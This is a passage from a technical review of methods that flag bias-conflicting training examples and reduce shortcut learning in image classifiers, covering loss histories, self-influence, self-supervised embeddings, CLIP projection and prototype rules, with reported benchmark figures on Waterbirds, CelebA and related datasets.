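The Sebra paper tests its ranking on UrbanCars and on a CelebA task in which the label is an emotion and the shortcuts are age and gender. When two shortcuts differ in strength, the correct ranking starts with examples aligned with both, followed by those aligned with only the stronger one, only the weaker one, and neither. Sebra's agreement with this ranking, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.85 on UrbanCars and 0.69 on CelebA. An earlier ranking method that needs human supervision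 reached 0.40 and 0.38.

Ranking images by the epoch in which an ordinary network learned them gave only 0.12 and 0.14, so the natural order of learning contains little usable information when there are two shortcuts. Removing the learned examples raised the figure on UrbanCars from 0.12 to 0.79, and the weights added another 0.06.

On UrbanCars, the older methods *Learning from Failure* and *Just Train Twice* had worst-group accuracies of 35.6% and 33.3%, close to ERM's 33.2%. A model trained with Sebra's ranking reached 73.8%. All of these methods used a small validation set with group labels to choose settings, so the result does not show how well Sebra would do without group labels.

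### Using the whole loss history

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tracked the share of conflicting examples that a network misclassified during training. The share dropped quickly, and at different rates on Waterbirds and CelebA, so a stopping point that suits one dataset may not suit another. Their method, TAB (targeted augmentations for bias mitigation), therefore records every example's loss at every epoch, so 100 epochs give each example a vector of 100 losses.

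Within each class, TAB splits these vectors into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. TAB treats the smaller cluster as conflicting and duplicates randomly chosen members until both clusters are the same size. It then trains a new network on the enlarged dataset. TAB adds no threshold or other setting that needs tuning.

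The trade-off is modest recall. The smaller clusters contained 41.4% of the conflicting images on Waterbirds, 41.3% on CelebA and 29.1% on a ten-colour version of Colored MNIST. On a task of distinguishing even from odd digits, they contained 66.1%. The paper also reports that conflicting images make up 66.5% of the enlarged Waterbirds set. This figure is hard to interpret because the repeated clusters make up only half of that set, and few of the other images can be conflicting.

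TAB raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 44.86% to 55.92%, while group DRO reached 68.54% in the same experiments. TAB's splitting step returns two clusters even when the data contain no shortcut. On a bird dataset with no known shortcut, TAB lowered average accuracy from 74.81% to 72.98%, while *Just Train Twice* lowered it to 69.92%.

### Self-influence

*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* borrows its score from the search for mislabelled data. Self-influence estimates how much the loss on a training example would change if that example were left out of training. A dog labelled "cat" has high self-influence, because nothing else in the data would lead a network to call it a cat. Retraining once per example would be far too slow, so the usual estimate is

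self-influence ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of the loss on the example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The score is large when an example pushes the network's parameters in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrains.

The score did poorly when applied directly to biased datasets, with a precision mostly below 25%. According to the paper, a seagull in a desert still looks like other seagulls, so a network that has learned something about seagulls can classify the image correctly without having trained on it. It can't predict the wrong label of a mislabelled dog in the same way. The remedy is to compute the score after five epochs of training with GCE, before the network learns the core feature. The paper calls the result bias-conditioned self-influence.

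To measure precision, the researchers flagged as many images as were truly conflicting, a number that nobody would know in practice. Precision and recall are then equal. They also built a smaller set by taking the 100 highest-scoring images in each class from three separate runs and keeping those that appeared in all three. The table gives precision in percent:

| Dataset | Conflicting share | Plain score | Bias-conditioned score | In all three runs |
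|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 31.9 | 92.1 | 68.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 39.4 | 82.9 | 97.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 37.9 | 44.0 | 73.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 63.3 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20.2 | 50.5 | 86.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.2 | 60.5 | 96.6 |

Bias conditioning usually helps, but on the most skewed version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 the plain score was much better. The figure for the three runs on that dataset is low because each class has only about 25 conflicting images, so a list of 100 can be at most about 25% correct before the runs are compared.

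On Waterbirds, 64.3% of the images found in all three runs were bias-conflicting. On BFFHQ, a dataset of faces, the share was 66.3%. Fine-tuning an ordinary Waterbirds model with the images found on that dataset raised its worst-group accuracy from 68.74% to 87.64%.

### Testing the network after it has converged

The methods so far either examine the network before it memorises the exceptions or try to prevent it from memorising them. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) instead examines the network after training. Kumar argues that the network classifies aligned images by one shared rule but fits conflicting images individually, so its predictions on the conflicting ones are more fragile. The method blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. This takes two predictions per image and requires no stopping point, score threshold or group labels.

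On Waterbirds, the blur flagged these shares of each group:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 7.3% | 70.7% |
| Waterbird | 69.6% | 3.5% |

The method flagged 462 images, of which 169 were bias-conflicting, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. Retraining with these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The same procedure with true group labels reached 85.8%.

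The group sizes help explain how such imprecise flags could help so much. Kumar's retraining divides each class into flagged and unflagged images and draws equally often from all four sets. About 76 waterbirds are flagged, and about 39 of them are on land. Waterbirds on land therefore make up about 13% of the images drawn, up from 1% in the original data. The other 37 or so flagged waterbirds are on water and were flagged by mistake, but they are too few to cancel this gain.

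The experiment covers one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not vary the amount of blur or compare the method with others under the same conditions. Another possible explanation for the flips is that the blur, which destroys fine detail but preserves coarse structure and colour, may hide the bird while leaving the forest or lake recognisable. The network would then rely on the background, which gives the wrong answer for exactly the conflicting images. If so, the same blur could fail on a shortcut that consists of fine detail, such as a small watermark. Testing several perturbations on several kinds of shortcut would help settle this.

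### What difficulty scores measure

Researchers also score training examples to select a small subset that is nearly as good to train on as the full dataset. One common score, EL2N, is the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) found that such scores largely track the spurious feature. When they removed the backgrounds from Waterbirds, the EL2N scores changed considerably. An ordinary-looking bird can score higher than an unusual one just because of its background.

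This is a defect in a score that should measure how hard the bird is to recognise, but it sometimes helps to find conflicting examples. On Waterbirds, networks trained on the 10% of images with the highest EL2N scores reached 88.13% worst-group accuracy, compared with 62.15% for a random 10%. On a version of UrbanCars, the same method reached only 28.53%, compared with 51.07% for a random selection.

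Their own method computes two scores for each example. It first trains a biased network, giving more weight after each epoch to the examples with the lowest loss. It then freezes that network and trains a second one, adding the first network's log-probabilities to the second's outputs. Since the first network already accounts for the shortcut, the second has to learn what is left, which should be the core feature. An example's average loss over training in the first network measures how hard its spurious feature is, and the same average in the second measures how hard its core feature is. Such averages are used to approximate memorisation, which takes much more compute to measure directly.

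The method clusters the loss histories from the biased network, much as TAB does, and treats the high-loss cluster as the examples without the shortcut. It fills the rest of the subset with other images, chosen by their core score. Ordinary training on 10% of Waterbirds selected this way reached 91.91% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.15% for class-balanced training on the full dataset. On a version of UrbanCars, the figures were 84.27% and 66.00%. These figures measure the final model's performance, not how accurately the method identifies examples without the shortcut.

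Fazla and Hashemi also proved, for a simplified model of very wide networks, when a high loss identifies a conflicting example. Let α be the share of aligned examples, and let βₛ and β꜀ be the strengths of the spurious and core features. If

βₛ · (2α − 1) > β꜀

then there is a period at the start of training in which the expected loss is below log 2 (the loss of a coin flip) for every aligned example and above it for every conflicting one. The theorem guarantees nothing after that period. It also requires a stronger shortcut when the correlation is weaker. If 95% of the examples are aligned, the spurious feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, but if 60% are aligned, it has to be five times as strong.

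## Why would a self-supervised embedding reveal the shortcut?

Most error-based methods have to examine a classifier while it still relies on the shortcut, because a large network eventually memorises the exceptions. An encoder trained without labels can't memorise them, since it never sees that a bird in a forest has the label "waterbird". This helps only if the embedding groups images by the shortcut, so that a waterbird on land lies closer to landbirds on land than to other waterbirds. That depends largely on how the training procedure alters the images.

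### How augmentation links images

The random alterations in self-supervised training, such as crops, are called augmentations. In a photograph of a gull over the sea, many crops cut off the beak or the feet, and some miss the bird altogether, but nearly all contain water. A crop that shows mostly water could also have come from a photograph of a landbird over the sea. The encoder has to place this crop near both photographs, which draws the two groups of photographs together even though the birds differ.

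Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, describe this with a quantity called connectivity. For two groups G₁ and G₂ it is

w(G₁, G₂) = average of w(x, x′) over all x in G₁ and x′ in G₂

where w(x, x′) is the probability that augmentation produces the views x and x′ from the same original image. Nobody can compute this directly for photographs, so the researchers used a proxy. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to tell two groups apart, tested it on heavily augmented images, and took its error rate as the connectivity. The table gives these error rates in percent. MetaShift is a set of cats and dogs in which the shortcut is an indoor or outdoor background.

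| Dataset | Same shortcut, different class | Same class, different shortcut | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| CelebA | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Colored MNIST (two classes) | 31.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| MetaShift | 16.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 |

On all four datasets, the shortcut links images more strongly than the class does, though only slightly on MetaShift. The proxy is imperfect because a high error rate can also mean that the two groups were hard for the classifier to separate before any augmentation, and telling a landbird from a waterbird is probably harder than telling a forest from a lake.

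### A four-group example

The effect on the embedding is easiest to see with made-up weights. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups are equally large and augmentation links them as follows:

| | Landbird, land | Waterbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Waterbird, land | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Landbird, water | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
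| Waterbird, water | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Hamidieh and colleagues analyse the spectral contrastive loss, a self-supervised loss that is easy to study mathematically. Minimising it makes the embeddings' dot products match this table as closely as possible. The best embeddings come from the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns of scores that multiplying by the table only rescales. The embedding keeps the patterns with the largest rescaling factors, called eigenvalues.

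To get the eigenvalue for the background, give the land groups a score of +1 and the water groups −1, and multiply the first row by these scores:

0.60 + 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.70

For the class, give landbirds +1 and waterbirds −1:

0.60 − 0.25 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.40

In an embedding with enough dimensions to represent both patterns, the distance between two groups is the square root of the sum of the eigenvalues for the features in which they differ. A waterbird on land is therefore closer to the wrong class, at a distance of √0.40 = 0.63 from landbirds on land and √0.70 = 0.84 from waterbirds on water.

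One more pattern assigns +1 to the bias-aligned groups and −1 to the bias-conflicting ones. Its eigenvalue is only 0.60 − 0.25 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30, so an embedding with too few dimensions for every pattern drops this one first. The embedding alone therefore doesn't separate conflicting images from aligned ones. Doing so requires class labels; the conflicting waterbirds are then those on the land side.

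A linear classifier can find the conflicting images. Suppose it learns the two classes from aligned images only, where bird and background always agree. The classifier with the widest margin weights the two features in proportion to their eigenvalues. For a waterbird on land, the class then contributes 0.40 towards "waterbird" and the background 0.70 towards "landbird", so the classifier predicts "landbird". It misclassifies exactly the conflicting images. A few conflicting images in the training data may not change this result, but the classifier could learn to use the class direction alone if there were many.

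Hamidieh and colleagues prove the general version, although their notation is inconsistent. The verbal definitions of α and β are the reverse of those in the formulas, and a corollary states that the spurious feature has the smaller margin. The formulas and the eigenvalues in the proof agree with each other. If β is the weight for images that share only the shortcut, α the weight for those that share only the class, ρ the weight within a group and γ the weight for images that share neither, then

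- spurious margin = √(ρ + β − α − γ)
- class margin = √(ρ + α − β − γ)

The paper assumes that augmentation changes the apparent class more often than it changes the shortcut, so β is at least as large as α and the spurious margin is larger.

In the example, the four groups are equally large, so the background doesn't predict the class, yet it still dominates the embedding. The embedding reveals whatever survives augmentation, and this is a shortcut only if it also correlates with the label. Balancing the groups before self-supervised training should therefore not reliably help. Hamidieh and colleagues tried three ways of balancing them on five datasets with SimSiam, a common self-supervised method. Worst-group accuracy changed by −19.4 to +4.1 points overall, and by −0.3 to +3.0 points on Waterbirds.

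### What the embeddings contain

An earlier workshop paper on the same idea, *Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations*, tested what a linear classifier can predict from a SimSiam embedding. On Waterbirds, the classifier identified the background with 87% accuracy and the bird with 56%, little better than guessing. This is an extreme case because the encoder was trained from scratch on a small dataset. On MetaShift, accuracy was similar for the background (65%) and the animal (67%), and the paper suggests that indoor and outdoor scenes may be harder to tell apart than cats and dogs.

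Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, made a similar comparison with MoCo, another self-supervised method. They trained two linear classifiers on the same embeddings, one to predict the label and one to predict the shortcut. Both learned from biased data. The table gives their accuracy in percent, where "balanced" means test data in which label and shortcut are unrelated:

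| Dataset | Label, biased data | Label, balanced data | Shortcut, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1% conflicting | 98.9 | 27.0 | 96.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% conflicting | 98.9 | 36.5 | 82.1 |
| CelebA | 94.0 | 75.4 | 90.6 |

The digit classifier seems nearly perfect when colour agrees with the digit, but its accuracy drops when they disagree. The colour classifier's accuracy barely changes. A linear classifier trained on these embeddings to predict the label ends up detecting the shortcut fairly well, as the four-group example predicts.

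### When the augmentations remove the shortcut

The example also implies that the embedding should fail to reveal the shortcut if augmentation destroys the shortcut more often than the core feature. The weights 0.25 and 0.10 then swap, and the class gets the eigenvalue of 0.70. Random colour shifts could do this to coloured digits, since they change the colour but not the shape. Hamidieh and colleagues trained their encoders without such shifts.

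This may explain a disagreement in the literature. Park, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*, left Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds out of their self-supervised experiments because their encoders were already insensitive to the shortcuts. They used SimCLR, but the SimCLR encoders of Hamidieh and colleagues reached only 43.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The MoCo encoders in the table above also represented the shortcuts in the other two datasets clearly. So a dataset's shortcut may be prominent in one self-supervised embedding and nearly absent from another.

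*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tests the mechanism by trying to weaken the links through the background. The method generates new backgrounds for each training image and trains the encoder to give all versions similar embeddings. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5% with this training and 89.6% with only the generated images and group DRO. The 2.9-point gain fits the theory, but the method requires knowing that the background is the shortcut.

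### Unsupervised logit adjustment

Tsirigotis and colleagues turned the linear classifier's weakness into a debiasing method, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA). It works as follows:

1. Train an encoder on the training images without labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier, or probe, on its embeddings with the ordinary class labels.
3. Treat the probe's prediction for each image as a stand-in for the missing record of the shortcut. In Colored MNIST, a prediction of "three" should mean "has the colour that usually goes with threes".
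4. Count how often each true label y occurs with each prediction b, which gives an estimate of the conditional probability p(y | b).
5. Train a second network, starting from the same encoder. During training, add η · log p(y | b) to its output for each class y, where η sets the strength of the adjustment. At test time, leave this term out.

Suppose η is 1 and 95% of the images that the probe calls waterbirds are waterbirds. For these images, the adjustment adds log 0.95 = −0.05 to the "waterbird" output and log 0.05 = −3.00 to the "landbird" output. If the second network has learned nothing yet and its own outputs are equal, an aligned waterbird already gets a probability of 0.95 for its correct class, so training on it changes the network very little. A landbird that the probe mistook for a waterbird gets only 0.05 for its correct class, and its gradient on the outputs is 19 times as large,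 which pushes the network to learn what the shortcut doesn't explain.

In uLA, disagreement between the probe and the label takes the place of an explicit list of flagged examples. A linear probe has little capacity to memorise exceptions, so the choice of when to stop training it matters less than in *Just Train Twice*. uLA also uses the probe's predictions instead of group labels to choose settings, so it needs no group labels at any stage.

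On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images, uLA with MoCo reached 62.5% accuracy on balanced test data, compared with 25.8% for ERM and 38.3% for group DRO. uLA's accuracy was 59.7% with BYOL and 50.1% with Barlow Twins, which trains the components of the embedding to be uncorrelated. The encoder supplies the probe's input and also initializes the second network, so these figures don't show which use accounts for Barlow Twins' lower accuracy. When only 0.5% of images were conflicting, uLA's accuracy fell to 34.4%, against 23.1% for ERM.

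The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. MaskTune, the other debiasing method here that uses no group labels, hides parts of the images in a second round of training.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| uLA | None | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| *Just Train Twice* | Validation | 86.0 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 |

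The CelebA result is more informative. The Waterbirds experiment used an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, as in earlier papers, so it doesn't test whether self-supervised training on Waterbirds itself would have revealed the background.

Replacing the probe's predictions with true shortcut labels improved the method only slightly on CelebA and Corrupted CIFAR-10. Starting from the pretrained encoder but training with the ordinary loss brought little improvement on these datasets, so most of the benefit came from the adjustment.

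Tsirigotis and colleagues built the sMPI3D dataset from photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The label is the object's shape and the shortcut is its colour. There are six shapes and six colours. Each shape appears in only some of the colours during training, but the test set contains all 36 combinations. With three colours per shape, uLA scored 80.5%, far above ERM (47.7%) and group DRO (46.0%). However, the researchers attribute this gain to the pretrained encoder and describe finding the shortcut in such data as an open problem.

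The probe's accuracy suggests why it failed. With three colours per shape, each colour also went with three shapes, so colour alone could predict the shape only a third of the time. The probe was right on 98% of the images with familiar combinations, so it must have used the shape as well. Its predictions therefore mostly repeated the label and gave little separate information about the colour. There were also no conflicting examples of the usual kind to find, because the combinations that would correct the classifier were missing.

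### A committee of biased classifiers

A single probe can also be unreliable because its errors depend on how it was trained. In *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained biased classifiers on CelebA. The share of conflicting images among a classifier's errors varied by up to four percentage points when only the random starting point differed, and it changed a great deal with the learning rate.

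Their method trains 30 or 40 small classifiers on frozen embeddings from BYOL. Each one learns from its own random subset of the training data. For CelebA, a subset contains 300 images and therefore only two or three blond men on average, so most committee members never learn to handle them. Each training image then gets the weight

w = 1 / (share of the committee that is right + 0.02)

An image that every member classifies correctly gets a weight of 0.98. The weight rises to 1.9 if half of them are correct and to 50 if none are. The main classifier trains with these weights on the same embeddings. The committee members also learn to imitate the main classifier on images outside their own subsets, so the weights of images it already classifies well gradually fall.

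Kim and colleagues report how much each part adds to worst-group accuracy on CelebA:

| Version | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the embeddings | 38.5 |
| Extra weight for one biased classifier's errors | 64.1 |
| Committee | 81.3 |
| Committee that also learns from the main classifier | 85.5 |

The jump from 64.1% to 81.3% is not entirely due to having more classifiers. The single-classifier version gave every error a weight of 50 and every other example a weight of 1, whereas the committee's weights are graded.

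Kim and colleagues chose self-supervised embeddings for the opposite reason to Tsirigotis and colleagues. They argue that the correlation between class and shortcut has less effect on an encoder trained without class labels, and they call its features "bias-free". Their results are mixed. On BAR, a dataset of actions and places, an ordinary classifier on the embeddings reached 60.9% on conflicting images, compared with 35.3% for ERM, but that encoder had started from ImageNet weights. On CelebA, the classifier scored 38.5% on the worst group, below the 47.2% they list for ERM with a larger network. Park and colleagues found that self-supervised encoders scored about 8.7 points below ERM on average.

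The two views are compatible if the embedding contains both features and the shortcut is easier to extract. The committee relies on this, because its members have to follow the shortcut to find the conflicting images, and the main classifier has to find the core feature in the same frozen embedding. If self-supervised training had discarded the core feature, as it nearly did in the SimSiam experiment on Waterbirds, no weighting of the training examples could recover it.

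Even with this method, Kim and colleagues had to decide what the core feature is. BYOL normally shifts hues during training, but they varied only brightness and contrast on CelebA because hair colour defines the label.

### Encoders with less room

In the four-group example, an embedding with room for only one pattern would keep the background and lose the class. Park and colleagues exploit a similar effect. They noticed that networks trained on Colored MNIST produce embeddings of lower effective rank as the correlation between digit and colour gets stronger. Effective rank measures how evenly an embedding spreads its variation over different directions:

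effective rank = −Σ sᵢ · log sᵢ

where sᵢ is the i-th singular value (the strength of one direction) divided by the sum of them all. Four equally strong directions give log 4 = 1.39. If one direction has 85% of the total and the other three have 5% each, the result is 0.59.

To make an encoder more biased, they add a term to the SimCLR loss that rewards correlation between the components of the embedding:

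rank loss = −Σ Cᵢⱼ² over all pairs i ≠ j

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between components i and j. The loss is lowest when all components carry the same information. Like uLA, the method then trains a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings. It flags the images this classifier gets wrong and gives them extra weight when a second linear classifier trains on embeddings from an ordinary SimCLR encoder.

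Park and colleagues scored the flags directly. Two of their tasks use UTKFace, a collection of face photographs.

| Task (shortcut) | SimCLR precision (%) | SimCLR recall (%) | Low-rank precision (%) | Low-rank recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, gender (age) | 68.3 | 44.6 | 68.7 | 75.9 |
| UTKFace, race (gender) | 33.4 | 39.6 | 30.0 | 50.9 |
| CelebA, heavy makeup (gender) | 52.3 | 28.2 | 55.3 | 32.5 |

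The rank loss raised recall on every task, but only the first improvement was large. On CelebA, the low-rank encoder still missed two thirds of the conflicting faces. Precision hardly changed.

Much of the final gain on the first task didn't require the biased, low-rank encoder. Plain SimCLR was 36.4% accurate on conflicting test images. Giving extra weight to the training examples that a linear classifier on the same SimCLR encoder misclassified raised accuracy to 53.0%, and using the low-rank encoder's errors instead raised it to 59.5%. On the makeup task, the corresponding accuracies were 46.9%, 50.1% and 58.4%, so most of the gain came from using the low-rank encoder. All of these figures may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the reported models by their accuracy on conflicting test images.

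The rank loss also works without self-supervised learning. When Park and colleagues added it to an ordinary classifier on Waterbirds, the classifier's errors identified bias-conflicting examples with 54.8% precision and 55.0% recall, compared with 49.0% and 48.8% for *Just Train Twice*.

### Removing the class from CLIP

CLIP, a large pretrained encoder, learns from captions, which often name the animal in the picture, so there is less reason to expect the background to dominate its embeddings than those of a self-supervised encoder. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) makes the background dominate by removing class information from CLIP's embeddings.

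CLIP can embed text as well as images. In the "project" step, the method embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" for each class and collects the results as the rows of a matrix Z. It then removes these directions from every image embedding by multiplying it by

Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

where I is the identity matrix. A linear classifier trained on the remainder has to find another way to predict the label. Suppose the bird and the background each have the value +1 or −1, they agree in 95% of images, and the label depends only on the bird. A linear regression that has access to both gives the background a weight of 0. Without the bird, the background's weight rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Zhu and colleagues prove that the weight rises in this way whenever the removed part is positively correlated with the shortcut, after accounting for the features that remain.

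In the "probe" step, the method splits each class into images the biased classifier gets right and images it gets wrong. It then trains a new linear classifier to predict these inferred groups from the full embeddings, with a correction for their unequal sizes similar to uLA's. The "aggregate" step adds up the new classifier's weights for the groups in each class, which leaves an ordinary bird classifier.

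On Waterbirds, the flags had 80.4% recall and 44.3% precision for the group with the lowest validation accuracy, using a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. *Just Train Twice* had 78.6% recall and 24.1% precision. The recalls correspond to 45 and 44 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so the main advantage was fewer false alarms. Precision here counts only members of that one group as correct, so it is stricter than precision for conflicting images in general.

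An ablation on the same CLIP model shows what each part contributes to worst-group accuracy, in percent:

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| Projection only | 54.4 | 29.4 |
| Correction for group sizes only | 81.6 | 70.0 |
| Both | 84.3 | 91.1 |
| Correction with true group labels | 86.8 | 91.5 |

On Waterbirds, removing class information from the embedding improves the correction's result by only 2.7 points over using flags from a classifier trained on the unprojected embedding. On CelebA, it adds 21.1 points and nearly matches the result with true group labels. With a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, the full method reached 87.2% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 65.9% and 28.3% for an ordinary linear classifier. The method still relied on group labels, though, because the researchers chose the final models by worst-group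 accuracy on validation data wherever a validation set existed.

### Differences between pretrained encoders

The four-group geometry also appears in large pretrained models. Mertia and colleagues found that when two images from different classes have very similar frozen embeddings, they overwhelmingly share the shortcut. With two classes and two backgrounds, one image in each pair that shares a background must be bias-conflicting, though similarity alone doesn't show which. This observation is the basis for flagging examples by embedding distance.

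Encoders differ in how strongly their embeddings reflect the background. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) compares four encoders on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures in which the link between breed and background changes between training and test. With one randomly chosen training image per class, accuracy was 68.1% with DINOv2, 46.2% with CLIP, 33.3% with EVA-02 and 31.8% with MoCo-v3. DINOv2 seems to represent breed much more prominently than the other three do, which helps in classifying dogs but makes a background shortcut harder to detect.

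The encoders ranked differently in the same comparison on Waterbirds, with CLIP at 71.9% and DINOv2 at 57.1%, and the results varied widely between runs. When the researchers replaced the real training images with optimised synthetic ones, three of the four encoders scored between 77.8% and 78.0%. A classifier that always answers "landbird" would score 77.8% on the standard test set, so these results are weak evidence about the embeddings.

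A method that relies on a single encoder can therefore miss shortcuts that the encoder doesn't capture well. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) proposes CHORD, which takes candidate ways of dividing the data from several sources, including pretrained encoders. The shortcut doesn't have to be prominent in the embedding of the model being corrected, as long as another source separates the images by it.

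## How do prototypes and clusters turn an embedding into flags?

Flagging bias-conflicting images requires class labels as well as an embedding. The simplest method averages the embeddings in each class and flags images that lie closer to another class's average than to their own.

### The prototype rule

1. Compute an embedding for every training image.
2. Average the embeddings in each class to get its prototype.
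3. Measure the distance from each image to every prototype.
4. Flag the image if the nearest prototype belongs to a class other than its own.

The rule needs no group labels, stopping point or score threshold. With two classes, it amounts to a linear classifier whose boundary is halfway between the prototypes, and the rule flags the examples that this classifier gets wrong.

The prototypes keep reflecting the background for as long as it correlates with the label, so a classifier based on them can't adapt to the exceptions the way a trained classifier can.

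### When the rule finds conflicting examples

Suppose each embedding has two coordinates. The core coordinate is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The spurious coordinate is +B for water backgrounds and −B for land backgrounds, so B measures how strongly the embedding represents the background compared with the bird. In each class, a share r > 0.5 of the images is bias-aligned.

The waterbird prototype then has a core coordinate of 1 and a spurious coordinate of

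m = rB − (1 − r)B = (2r − 1)B

and the landbird prototype lies at (−1, −m). A waterbird on land lies at (1, −B). Its squared distances are

- to the waterbird prototype: (B + m)²
- to the landbird prototype: 4 + (B − m)²

The rule flags the image if the distance to its own prototype is larger, which means 4Bm > 4, or

B²(2r − 1) > 1

The same condition applies to landbirds on water, so in this idealised case the rule flags either all the conflicting images or none. It never flags aligned images, because they are always closer to their own prototype.

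For the rule to work, B has to exceed 1.05 when r = 0.95 and 2.24 when r = 0.6. The threshold is higher at r = 0.6 because a weaker correlation moves both prototypes towards the middle of the spurious axis. If B is 1 or less, the rule finds nothing at any r. In the four-group example of the previous section, the background had an eigenvalue of 0.70 and the class 0.40, so B² is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75. If the same geometry held with groups of unequal size, the rule would work as long as more than 79% of each class was aligned.

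Real embeddings vary within each group, so the threshold is gradual rather than sharp. At the threshold, the rule flags about half of the conflicting images. With r = 0.95, B = 1.5 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both coordinates, it flags 89% of the conflicting images and about 0.02% of the aligned ones.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem. If an image of a landbird on land is mislabelled "waterbird", its embedding lies among those of the landbirds, so the rule flags it whatever the value of B.

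A very strong shortcut can also cause false flags if some classes are more skewed than others. In CelebA, 94% of the blond people are women, compared with 52% of the others. By the same calculation, the rule flags the blond men once B exceeds 1.27. Above 2.09, it also flags all the non-blond women, who are far more numerous.

### A method built on the rule

The same condition appears in a theorem by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*. Their data model has the two coordinates above plus random noise in further coordinates, and they write ρ for r. They require

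1 − (2ρ − 1)²B⁴ < 0

Since ρ is above 0.5, taking the square root gives B²(2ρ − 1) > 1. The extra noise has the same average in both classes, so it cancels when we subtract one squared distance from the other.

Their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), applies the rule to embeddings from an ordinary trained classifier, not a self-supervised encoder. It has four steps:

1. Split each class into flagged and unflagged images.
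2. Average the two groups separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages. For waterbirds, the averages are (1, −B) and (1, B), so the midpoint is (1, 0), a waterbird with no particular background.
3. Learn a scale and an offset for each component of the embedding that move all images towards the midpoint of their class. In the two-coordinate model, the best solution shrinks the background to zero and leaves the bird unchanged.
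4. Train a new classifier on the transformed embeddings, drawing equally from flagged and unflagged images. This step leaves out flagged images that are still closer to another class after the transformation, which should remove many of the mislabelled ones.

The paper's second theorem states that, under the same condition on B and ρ, the midpoint in step 2 equals the class average in data without the correlation.

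The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, with negation words as the shortcut. CivilComments consists of online comments, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays.

| Dataset | ERM | NSF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 84.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 68.1 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
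| CivilComments | 57.1 | 79.5 | 69.9 |
| CheXpert | 31.2 | 70.2 | 74.5 |

The flags contribute much of the gain. When Li and colleagues replaced the two groups in step 2 with random ones on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.1% to 74.0%. They do not report the precision or recall of the flags.

The flags may not work for the reason given in the theorem. The researchers learned the transformation from validation images, and the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so r is 0.5. If the prototypes came from the same images, the condition could not hold for any B. The rule could still work if the classifier had merged bird and background into a single direction. If the coordinate along that direction is the sum of the core and spurious features, the prototypes lie at +1 and −1 even in balanced data. A waterbird on land lies at 1 − B, which is closer to the landbird prototype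 whenever B exceeds 1. The flags would then be the errors of a biased classifier on images it had not trained on.

NSF assumes that the spurious feature is strong, but not that the simpler feature is spurious. To check this, Li and colleagues swapped the roles on CelebA, making gender the label and hair colour the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 90.6% to 92.4%, while average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%. They acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker shortcuts.

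### Refining the prototypes

The basic rule uses prototypes that the majority has already pulled towards its background. A three-stage procedure by Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, corrects for this:

1. Scale every embedding to length 1 and compute one prototype per class.
2. Classify the training images by their nearest prototype. Within each class, compute one new prototype for the correctly classified images and another for each wrong class that some of its images were mistaken for.
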